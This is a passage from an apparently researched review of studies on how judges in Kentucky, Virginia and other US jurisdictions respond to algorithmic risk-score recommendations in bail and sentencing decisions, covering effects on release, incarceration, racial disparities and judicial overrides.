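The recommendation was far more lenient than judges had been. It covered the roughly 90% of cases rated low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that matching the judges' existing practice would have meant recommending lenient bail for scores below 4, rather than below 14. The scores rank defendants by risk, but the recommendation also depends on a choice about how much risk the court should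 accept. Legislators who wanted more money bail could have used the same scores to recommend it.

### More lenient bail, few extra releases

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) was the first study of the reform, and it compared Kentucky's outcomes before and after the change. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points (The Intercept, 2020). But the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%, according to a brief for the American Constitution Society (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018). If judges had always followed the recommendation, that share would have risen by 37 points. The same brief found that a sentencing reform in Virginia also had little effect on incarceration.

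Lenient bail rose much more than release because many people with money bail don't stay in jail. Before the law, only about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail, yet 63% were released. Many of the others must have paid or had their terms eased later, since officers report back to the court when someone is still in jail after 24 hours. If a judge drops money bail for someone who would have paid it, that person keeps the money but the release rate doesn't change. Lenient bail rose 13 points and release rose four, which suggests that only about three in ten of the people newly spared money bail would otherwise have stayed in jail. This estimate is rough because the two rises may not cover exactly the same defendants.

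Stevenson also found that missed court dates and rearrests before trial increased with the additional releases. Kentucky's law mainly urged judges to accept more risk. Unlike the New York simulation, it wasn't designed to improve the choice of whom to release, and it gave judges no new way to rank defendants.

The changes did not last. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform. The increase in release without money bail faded more slowly, but more than half of it was gone by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways". That probably explains much of the decline, but Kentucky also replaced its risk tool with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so judges in the later years were hearing the results of a different formula.

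Judges also varied widely. The median judge released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted such release to more than 70%, and others almost never did. These rates count every decision that matched the recommendation, including those the judge would have made without it.

### Comparing a score of 13 with a score of 14

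Stevenson measured the effect of the whole reform, while Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. She used more than 130,000 first bail decisions made between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013, a period in which the risk formula didn't change. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. She excluded those charges because otherwise the mix of people in jail would have changed at the same time as the recommendation.

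She first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which had no new recommendation. Lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common in the low- and moderate-risk cases, an increase of about half from a base of 31%, while high-risk cases showed no similar rise. But some judges may have started hearing risk levels only when the law made them compulsory, so the increase could include an effect of the risk levels as well as the recommendation.

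To separate the two, Albright compared people on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 got a recommendation for lenient bail. Lenient bail was then 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it.

The recommendation can't explain that whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one person and "high" for the other, and people just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60%, compared with 40% just below it). But both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the new gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of people who scored 14, so this is an increase of nearly 40% relative to that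 rate.

If officers didn't always mention the risk level before the law, the words "moderate" and "high" would have affected the old gap less than the new one, and the subtraction would still wrongly count some of their effect as the recommendation's. Albright estimated how often judges had used the levels from the gap at the line between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides of that line, so the gap there should reflect only the words "low" and "moderate".

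| Line between | Does the recommendation differ across the line? | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | Only after the law | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | Never | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the lower line, the old gap was 80% of the new one, which suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. If the words "moderate" and "high" caused the whole 6.5-point old gap at the upper line, their effect would have been 6.5 divided by 0.8, or 8.1 points, had judges used the levels in every case. The old gap would then be 1.6 points too small, and the estimated effect of the recommendation would fall from 6.2 to 4.6 points. If the words had no effect, the estimate would stay at 6.2. Albright's estimate of a 30 to 40% increase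 for marginal cases comes from this range.

An earlier draft of the same paper (Albright, 2024) gave a figure of almost 50% for these marginal cases, based on 7.6 points before any such adjustment. McKay also reports 50%, from another draft. The 2025 version still gives an increase of about 50%, but that figure covers all low- and moderate-risk cases and includes any effect of compulsory risk levels.

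The range of 30 to 40% is less precise than it looks. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The range also leaves out the uncertainty in the 80% figure, which depends on a change of 2.0 points at the lower line that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

Another check supports her conclusion without relying on the cutoffs. Some people arrested for misdemeanours had no risk points, meaning no convictions, no pending charges and no missed hearings. Judges could see that these people were low risk without the label "low". Even so, the share given lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%. That increase is hard to explain by better information about risk.

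### How a small effect and a large one can both be right

Stevenson's four points and Albright's 30 to 40% sound contradictory, but they describe different things.

| What changed | For whom | Level before or without the advice | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release from jail before trial | Low and moderate risk | 63% | 4 points |
| Lenient bail, whole reform | Low and moderate risk | 31% | About 15 points |
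| Lenient bail, recommendation alone | Close to the high-risk line | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points |

An increase of 30 to 40% sounds large partly because lenient bail was so rare for these defendants. Out of every 100 people near the line, about five or six avoided money bail because of the recommendation, and most of the rest still faced it. Some of those five or six would have paid and gone home anyway, so the effect on the jail population would be even smaller. Albright's data also end in June 2013, and she reports an average for the two years after the law, while Stevenson followed the decline for longer.

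The recommendation changed judges' decisions, but it did little to reduce the jail population because judges kept overriding it, many of the people it helped would have been released anyway, and its effect on decisions faded.

### Who takes the blame

Judges who already know a prediction have no reason to respond to a recommendation that only conveys it. Albright suggests that the Kentucky recommendation worked by making a release that goes wrong less damaging to the judge. Everyone can see the mistake when a defendant given lenient bail commits a crime, but nobody can know that a person kept in jail would have done no harm. A recommendation from the legislature lets the judge share the blame for the visible mistakes.

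In her model, a judge grants lenient bail if

p < (q × D) / M,

where p is the chance that the defendant commits misconduct after lenient bail, q is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, D is the cost to the judge of detaining someone, and M is the cost to the judge of misconduct after lenient bail. Suppose q is 40%, D is 1 and M is 4. The judge then grants lenient bail to anyone whose risk is below 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, M falls to 2 and the limit rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk now gets lenient bail, although the judge's opinion of that risk hasn't changed.

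The model correctly predicts that lenient bail would rise for low- and moderate-risk cases and stay about the same for high-risk ones. It rose by 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13, the low- and moderate-risk range. But the evidence that blame was the reason is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. In New York City, according to a news report that Albright quotes, judges routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime, and some critics said the bail didn't fit his risk assessment. These cases make the explanation plausible, but they don't measure how much blame a Kentucky judge expected to avoid.

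Other explanations fit the same numbers. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, which had put it in a statute, whether or not anyone would blame them. Some may have found it easier to accept the default than to give a reason for departing from it, although a reason took only a few words. Judges may also have learned something from the recommendation. They knew that a defendant was rated "moderate" risk but not what percentage that meant, and they could have taken the law as a sign that the risk was lower than they had thought. The rise for people with no points is evidence against this last explanation, but not against the other two.

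If judges follow recommendations because overriding them takes effort, a court could get them to do so more often by requiring a written explanation for each override. If they follow them to avoid blame, it might help more for officials to defend judges publicly when a recommended release goes wrong.

Kentucky elects its judges, and Stevenson and Doleac argue that elections encourage them to jail too many people. They accept that a risk score could in theory protect judges politically, but they also see elections as a reason such reforms achieve little. Both could be true if a recommendation removes only some of the blame judges face. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. But New Jersey's law was a comprehensive bail reform, so how the state chooses judges may not explain the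 difference.

### Equal scores and unequal bail

After Kentucky introduced the new recommendation, a racial gap that had barely existed before emerged in bail decisions for people with the same score, even though the recommendation depended only on that score. This finding comes from Albright's 2024 draft, and she left the analysis out of the April 2025 version.

Among defendants with low or moderate risk, judges granted lenient bail to 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants before the law. The law raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Afterwards, white defendants with low or moderate risk were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to get lenient bail. Albright also compared defendants with identical scores and found that white defendants were consistently more likely to get lenient bail when the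 scores were low enough for the recommendation to apply.

Black defendants had higher scores on average, so the recommendation would have produced some gap even if every judge had followed it. Across all risk levels, that gap would have been 3.3 points, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

Such a gap can appear even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 defendants, all with the same score, and both judges initially grant lenient bail to 30% of them. The first county's judge then responds strongly to the recommendation, while the second county's judge hardly responds.

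| | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail before | Lenient bail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First county | 950 | 50 | 30% | 50% |
| Second county | 600 | 400 | 30% | 35% |
| White defendants in both counties | 1,550 | – | 30% | 44% |
| Black defendants in both counties | – | 450 | 30% | 37% |

Each judge treats everyone in the county alike, but most of the Black defendants live where the judge ignored the advice.

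Most of Kentucky's gap seems to have arisen in this way. In more than half of its counties, under 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the difference between the effects for Black and white defendants shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Allowing for each county's response gave a similar result. Stevenson had likewise found no remaining change in racial disparities once she allowed trends to differ between courts. These results don't rule out unequal treatment by some individual judges, because a quarter of the difference remained and the estimate is imprecise.

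Albright then looked at the 114 judges who had made at least 50 bail decisions both before and after the law. Together they handled 97.5% of the low- and moderate-risk cases. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4.1 points for every 10-percentage-point difference in that share.

She suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to protect them less from political criticism. If so, race would still be part of the reason for the gap, even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. But the judges with more Black defendants may also have differed in other ways, such as working in larger counties with more competitive elections, having more years on the bench and more settled habits, or having seen more of the people they released miss court.

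## Virginia: risk scores in felony sentencing

Virginia was the first state to make a risk score a formal part of sentencing. As in Kentucky, legislators hoped that advice to judges would keep low-risk people out of jail and prison, and judges still made the final decision. But a sentencing judge deals with people who have already been convicted, and can consider what they deserve as well as what they might do next.

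### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes how legislators tried to prevent the resulting shortage of prison beds. They told a new body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, to identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for jail or prison, so that judges could give them milder sentences. After trials in six judicial circuits, the Commission introduced its Nonviolent Risk Assessment statewide in July 2002.

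The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies if they have no violent convictions and the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes people who sold large amounts of cocaine and those whose offence carries a mandatory term. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests, felony convictions and past incarceration. The Commission derived the points from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. The total is meant to predict whether a person will be convicted of a new felony within three years of release.

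Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been to jail or prison five or more times as an adult adds nine. If a court convicted the hypothetical 21-year-old of felony theft and the guidelines recommended jail, he would get 13 points for his age.

If the total is below the cutoff, the officer recommends diversion by ticking the box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet. For someone whose guidelines sentence is jail (up to 12 months), diversion means probation or another sentence in the community. For someone facing prison (more than 12 months), it can also mean a shorter stay in jail. Above the cutoff, the officer leaves the box blank and the guidelines sentence stands. Judges have to explain in writing why they depart from the guidelines, but they can ignore a ticked box without giving a reason.

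The score only weakly distinguishes people who reoffend from those who don't. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac report an AUC of 0.579, well below the usual range for bail tools. A machine-learning model they built from more detailed records reached only 0.591, so the simple points system isn't the main problem. People who have all committed low-level, nonviolent felonies share many of the traits that usually help a tool tell people apart.

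The tool appears more accurate in the Commission's own 2012 check. Of drug offenders rated low risk, 12% had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 44% of those rated higher. For larceny and fraud, the figures were 19% and 38%. These rates imply AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.61 for the low-risk label alone. The gap between the two checks is hard to interpret because they used different samples and Virginia revised the tool soon afterwards, dropping employment and marital status.

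### Why sentencing is a harder test

Judges should not punish defendants before trial, but punishment is part of sentencing. Garrett and Monahan distinguish retributive theories, which hold that a sentence should match the offender's blame for a past crime, from utilitarian theories, which hold that it should prevent future crime. A strict retributivist would not use a risk score. Many scholars and the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws, take a mixed view in which blame sets the outer limits of a sentence and risk can affect where it falls within them. Virginia's tool fits this view because, on paper, it can only make a sentence milder.

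It is hard to tell whether a bail judge misjudged the risk or had another aim, and it is harder with a sentencing judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this difficulty the omitted payoff problem.

### Individual sentences moved

The main evidence on the tool comes from Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) and their 2019 working paper of the same title, which gives some results in more detail. They matched the Commission's records of felony sentences to court records to obtain defendants' race and sex.

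They first compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who had almost the same score but a ticked box. Those just above were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The two groups had similar ages, criminal records and sentences recommended by the guidelines, and there was no sign that officials had adjusted scores to move people across the cutoff.

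The effect extended beyond people near the cutoff. No scores exist for people sentenced before 2002, so the researchers estimated them from age, offence and criminal history. After Virginia adopted the tool, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest estimated risk and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

Judges still overrode most recommendations to divert. They diverted 44% of people with a ticked box and 16% of people without one. The 28-point gap overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have diverted many people with low scores anyway.

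### The totals did not

To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for people eligible for it with the change for other people convicted of felonies. If sentences in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, any difference between the changes is the tool's effect. The comparison covers about 64,700 cases, from two years before the tool was introduced to two years after. The ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors in the appendix.

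| Outcome for eligible people | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 points |
| Sentence length | +4% | −0.4% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 points |

None of these effects is clearly different from zero, but the ranges include almost none of the reductions that legislators wanted. When the researchers measured reoffending over the three years after release instead of after sentencing, new convictions rose by a statistically significant 1.6 points. There was no clear change when they counted new charges instead of convictions.

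The tool only recommends milder sentences, but total incarceration didn't change. If judges became more lenient towards people with a ticked box, they must have become harsher towards everyone else. They seem to have treated a blank box as a recommendation for a harsher sentence.

Something similar happened with a second tool, which Virginia introduced in 2001 for people convicted of sex offences. It only authorizes longer sentences, by raising the top of the guidelines range by 50%, 100% or 300%. People just above its first cutoff got sentences about 34% longer than people just below. But across all rape cases, the chance of incarceration fell by five percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told the researchers that they could point to a low score if a lenient sentence went wrong. Albright later proposed the same explanation for Kentucky's bail decisions.

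The nonviolent tool did move jail and prison places from people with low scores to people with high ones, so crime might have been expected to fall somewhat. The working paper tested whether time behind bars had cancelled this benefit by making people more likely to offend afterwards. Instead, it found that people just above the cutoff, who got harsher sentences, were eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. That figure is probably too high, since the cutoff put only about six more people in every 100 behind bars, but it doesn't support the idea that harsher sentences caused more crime.

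Judges may also have swapped too few low-risk prisoners for high-risk ones to noticeably lower the rate of new charges. Among people on the borderline of a prison sentence, imprisoning someone from the riskiest third reduced the chance of new charges by about 13 percentage points more than imprisoning someone from the safest third. At that rate, a court would have to make about eight swaps for every 100 defendants to lower the rate of new charges by one percentage point. Virginia judges were probably making far fewer.

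### Young defendants

Stevenson and Doleac's explanation is that judges wouldn't use the tool's most powerful predictor, youth. Young people reoffend more, so the tool scores them as high risk. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame and more leniency, because young people are more impulsive, easier to influence and likely to grow out of crime.

Stevenson and Doleac counted defendants under 23 as young, since the tradition of leniency doesn't extend to people in their late twenties. Among defendants with the same guidelines sentence, young ones were 15 percentage points less likely than older ones to be rated low risk. But judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to divert young defendants than older ones with the same score and guidelines sentence, whether the score was above or below the cutoff.

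Judges reduced the tool's effect on young people but didn't eliminate it. After Virginia introduced the tool, the chance of jail or prison for defendants under 23 rose by about four percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences lengthened by about 12%.

### Who got longer or shorter sentences than the score suggested

Factors other than age also mattered. The appendix compares people with the same score, guidelines sentence and judge, and adjusts for a second, more detailed prediction of their risk.

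| Characteristic | Difference in sentence |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Unemployment, like youth, adds points to the score, so judges were offsetting part of the tool's effect. They may have sympathized with people who stole or sold drugs because they were poor.

The result for race is more troubling. Black defendants' sentences were about 27% longer when only the score was held constant. Differences in the guidelines sentence account for almost half of that gap, and differences between judges account for a small additional part. The remaining 13% barely changed after adding the detailed risk prediction, which included race, so it doesn't reflect any recorded difference in risk, though it could reflect facts missing from the records. The sentences also don't reflect judges' choices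 alone, because most felony cases in Virginia end in guilty pleas, and judges often approve a sentence that prosecutors negotiated.

The tool had no detectable effect on the racial gap in sentences statewide, although the working paper's estimates don't rule out a moderate increase. Black defendants had higher scores, but judges were sentencing them more harshly before the scores existed.

### Large differences between judges

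In the year to June 2016, judges gave alternative sentences to 42% of the people whom the tool rated low risk and 23% of those it rated higher. Garrett and Monahan found that the rate for low-risk people ranged from 7% to 85% among individual judges and from 22% to 67% among circuits. For higher-risk people, judges' rates ranged from 0% to 60%. Some judges therefore gave alternative sentences to higher-risk people far more often than other judges did to low-risk people. The most extreme rates may come from judges with few cases, but chance is unlikely to explain the differences between circuits.

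These are only agreement rates. Stevenson and Doleac came closer to measuring how much each judge used the tool by estimating how sharply the judge's sentences changed at the cutoff. Even among the half of judges with the largest changes, the tool did not reduce incarceration or reoffending. These judges' sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient toward white defendants with high scores. Sorting judges this way is imprecise, and the researchers treat the result as a warning sign rather than a general finding.

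### A fading effect

The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the tool's first two years. It had shrunk by the third, and in most later periods the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk people whom judges diverted also fell gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

Part of the early drop may have come from a change to the cutoff. The Commission raised it by three points in July 2004, at the start of the tool's third year, so later estimates compare people around a different score. Stevenson and Doleac report that the change affected few defendants, and it can't explain a decline that lasted more than a decade. They suggest that the decline occurred because judges paid attention to the tool only while it was new and training sessions reminded them of it, or because they tried it and didn't find it useful.

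Judges had little to remind them of the tool later. Garrett and Monahan asked for the training that judges receive on it and found that it consisted of two slides in a 26-slide presentation for new appointees. In Kentucky, too, the shift toward more lenient bail decisions faded, which suggests that an evaluation covering only the first year or two may overstate a tool's lasting effect.

### What the judges say

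Between November 2017 and January 2018, Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges, who handle felony cases, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought that the sentence for a drug or property crime should depend partly on the risk that the offender will commit another crime. Eight in ten also said they were familiar with the tool. About half always or almost always considered its result, and another third usually did. About half said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience, while a third relied mainly on experience. One judge reported paying little attention to the worksheets and likened using them to going to psychics.

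These answers suggest much heavier use than the sentencing data do. The judges who replied may have been the more interested half, and the survey came after the tool's revision, so its results aren't fully comparable with the sentencing data. A judge can also sincerely consider a score in every case and almost never change a sentence because of it.

Many judges cited a lack of good alternatives as a reason for not diverting people. Seven in ten rated local options, such as drug treatment, less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more options would change how they sentenced. One reported a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview. In a related analysis, Garrett and Monahan found that judges used alternatives more in districts with more treatment available. That is only a correlation, and Stevenson and Doleac noted in their 2018 brief that diversion was uncommon even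 in many of the state's most populous counties.

Diversion also often involved no treatment. Of the low-risk people who received an alternative sentence in 2016, 20% got substance abuse treatment, and 47% went to jail instead of prison. More treatment places would probably raise the diversion rate, but a judge doesn't need one to replace a prison term with a few months in jail.

### If judges had always complied

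Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Diversion from prison can include time in jail, so the result depends on what counts as following a recommendation, and the appendix gives four versions of the simulation. In the table, "average" means the average sentence for people with the same score and guidelines recommendation, and the last column shows how much worse defendants under 23 would have fared than older ones.

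| Low-risk people | Everyone else | Share jailed or imprisoned | Sentence length | Under-23s, relative to older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time behind bars | Actual sentence | −19 points | −40% | +12 points |
| 12 months in jail if facing prison, otherwise none | Actual sentence | −7 points | −12% | +8 points |
| 12 months in jail if facing prison, otherwise none | Average | +5 points | −20% | +11 points |
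| No time behind bars | Average | −7 points | −51% | +16 points |

Sentences get shorter in every version. The rise in the third row is probably an artefact. An average of several sentences is almost never zero, so nearly everyone without a recommendation counts as going to jail. In all four versions, young defendants are worse off by much more than the four points seen in practice. Racial gaps change less, and in different directions.

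According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the published simulation also predicted slightly more reoffending. Legislators might have accepted that, since their main aim was to free prison beds. But the prediction depends on the weak assumption that people whom judges locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

The selective labels problem arises here too. The prediction is too low if judges imprisoned people because of warning signs that the score missed. The New York researchers could reduce this uncertainty by comparing strict and lenient judges who heard similar cases. That is harder in Virginia, where many counties have only one judge.

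### Telling a mistake from another aim

Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges spare young people on purpose, and that earlier research may therefore have exaggerated how badly judges predict. The long tradition of leniency toward the young makes this plausible. But a judge who simply underestimates how often 20-year-olds reoffend would hand down the same sentences, and the data don't show which explanation is right. The argument is also weaker for New York's bail decisions, because Rambachan and Ludwig's test allowed for judges applying a different standard to younger defendants, and some judges still failed it.

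Judges make a mistake, by their own standards as well as the tool's, when they think a defendant is dangerous and he isn't. But a judge who gives probation to a young man she knows is likely to steal again is accepting that risk for the sake of something else the law lets her value. Legislators who dislike such leniency can change the law on youth, or remove age from the score and accept weaker predictions.

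Other overrides call for different remedies. When a judge jails a low-risk addict because the county has no treatment programme, the prediction may be right and the judge may agree with the recommendation, so the remedy is to fund treatment. When Black defendants get longer sentences than white defendants with the same score, some of the difference may have other causes, but no legitimate aim of sentencing justifies a preference based on race. The hardest case is a judge who imprisons a low-risk thief because she believes he deserves it. Retribution is a lawful aim and the recommendation is voluntary, but if enough judges reason this way, the legislature's plan to save prison beds will fail even though nobody has made an error.

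Virginia's records don't show which of these kinds an override belongs to, because judges don't have to explain why they ignored a ticked box. Garrett and Monahan asked judges about requiring a written reason for refusing to divert a low-risk person. Six in ten thought the requirement would lead to more diversion, but two-thirds opposed it. One estimated that it would add three to ten minutes to each such sentencing.

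## Which judges follow the advice, and whose overrides are sound

If courts made judges explain every override, judges would probably override less often. Decisions could get better or worse, depending on which overrides disappeared. A court can't tell which judges are doing better just by counting overrides, because a judge who overrides often may have good reasons, and one who rarely overrides may do it badly.

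### Following advice to release

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study from the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) examined how often judges release people before trial when a risk assessment instrument recommends it. About 15% of judges followed such advice less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges often rejected the advice because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the grade of the charge. Goh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about criminal history in New York.

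The area a judge represents and the judge's previous occupation and age helped predict how often the judge followed the advice. But everything the researchers knew about the judges explained only half of the variation, so a court can't rely on judges' backgrounds to predict who will use a new tool.

Judges who most often followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Much of that difference is a matter of definition, because following advice to release people means releasing them.

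The more informative result is that the recidivism rate was no different for defendants assigned to the two groups of judges. This is surprising because people can't commit new offences in the community while they are in jail. Suppose each group hears 100 cases, and the frequent followers release 75 people while the others release 25. If a tenth of those released are rearrested before trial, there should be seven or eight rearrests among the frequent followers' defendants and two or three among the others'. Equal rates could mean that the extra people released were very low risk, or that jail only postponed offences or made later ones more likely. Reoffending could also have risen by too little for the study to detect.

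Racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the advice more often. Some of this may be because, at the same ratio between groups, the gap in percentage points shrinks when a judge detains fewer people. If one judge detains 80% of Black defendants and 70% of white defendants, the gap is ten points, while if another detains 16% and 14%, the ratio is the same but the gap is two points. The second judge would still detain far fewer Black defendants.

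Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom follow the advice did so more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without affecting public safety. That prediction assumes that the people strict judges now detain are much like those lenient judges release. A judge's area also helps predict how often they follow the advice, so some of the differences between judges may be due to where they work.

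### When the advice is to detain

Following advice increases releases only when the advice is to release. Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, studied 8,486 people in a large southeastern county in 2017 and 2018. The county's grid never recommended detention, but pretrial staff could, and did for 78% of these people. Judges detained only 39%.

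Judges agreed with the recommendation 53% of the time. In 3,635 of the 3,987 overrides, the judge released someone whom staff had recommended detaining. If judges had followed every recommendation, the detention rate would have doubled.

Among released people whose cases had closed, police rearrested 17% of those released by an override and 7% of those released on staff advice. Staff had recommended detention for the first group because they thought those people were riskier, so the gap alone does not show that the overrides were reckless. Bechtel and colleagues adjusted for risk scores, age and other characteristics and found no clear link between following the advice and rearrest, violent rearrest or missed court dates. The adjusted comparison covers only 1,575 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

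Judges can also follow advice more often without making better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

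### A city where judges decide from a report

To judge the quality of overrides, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) tries to work this out for a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. It reports that 90% of the city's judges did worse than its algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. The 2023 working paper of the same title has the same main result and gives the detailed figures.

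The study covers 37,855 first bail hearings before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a points system based on facts such as age, prior arrests and pending charges. It gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new arrests and releasing everyone else, sometimes with phone or in-person check-ins.

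| Algorithm's advice | Cases | Judges followed it | Judges overrode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 28,208 | 3,784 (12%) |
| Detain | 5,863 | 2,721 | 3,142 (54%) |

Defendants appeared by video from jail, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges usually decided beforehand, from a written report that contained the scores, the recommendation and details the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges. The researchers obtained copies of these reports, so they could see much more of what the judges knew than researchers usually can.

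The advice had some influence. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. The score on the report also rose from 5 to 6 at that point, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

The overrides in the table reflect more than judges' choices. The researchers counted people as released if they got out before trial, and as detained if they couldn't pay their bail. Of the people who got out despite a recommendation to detain them, 82% had paid money bail, and some of their judges may have expected them to stay in jail. Pretrial staff had recommended departing from the algorithm in 31% of the cases where judges overrode advice to release, so in those cases the judge was agreeing with a colleague.

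### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues isolate the second reason by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked people exactly as the algorithm does would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however strict or lenient she was. Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested for a new offence before the case ends.

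The algorithm would release some people whom judges detained, and we can't observe what they would have done if released, so the selective labels problem arises again. The lenient-judge comparison in New York avoided this problem, but Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes from differences between judges.

The researchers start with all defendants at or below a certain score. The algorithm's detailed scale for new arrests runs from 0 to 30, and about 80% of defendants score 17 or less. As in New York, judges work rotating shifts, so once the researchers adjust for shift and time, each judge's share of the group should be about as risky as any other judge's.

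Suppose one judge releases 80% of the people in this group, and 14% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and 13.5% of those released commit misconduct. We can extend a straight line through these two points to estimate what would happen if a judge released the whole group, as the algorithm would. About 13% would be expected to commit misconduct. The real calculation fits a line through the results of all 62 judges and also gives 13.0%.

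The researchers repeated this for nine cutoffs and connected the results. The estimated misconduct rate rises from 11.5% when the algorithm releases the safest 69% of defendants to 14.7% when it releases everyone.

Now take an invented judge who hears 1,000 cases, releases 800 people and sees 136 of them commit misconduct.

| Who chooses the 800 people to release | Misconduct rate | People who commit misconduct |
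|---|---|---|
| The judge | 17.0% | 136 |
| The algorithm | 13.0% | 104 |
| A lottery | 14.7% | 118 |

The judge's misconduct rate is four points above the algorithm's, and she would have done better by choosing at random. If only 96 of her 800 defendants had committed misconduct, she would have done better than the algorithm, presumably because she had useful information that it lacked.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

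The misconduct rate among people judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been at the same release rate, a substantial difference given that about 16% of the people they released committed misconduct. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than a lottery.

The lottery figure compares all of a judge's releases, including the many decisions where the judge and the algorithm agreed, with a random selection of the same size. It isn't based on evaluating each override separately, so it doesn't show that most overrides were no better than chance.

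The estimate that 10% of judges beat the algorithm has a standard error of six percentage points, so the true share could be above 20% or close to zero. The evidence that differences between judges persist is stronger. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If one judge's estimated performance relative to the algorithm was a percentage point worse than another's in the earlier half, it was about 0.7 points worse in the later half on average.

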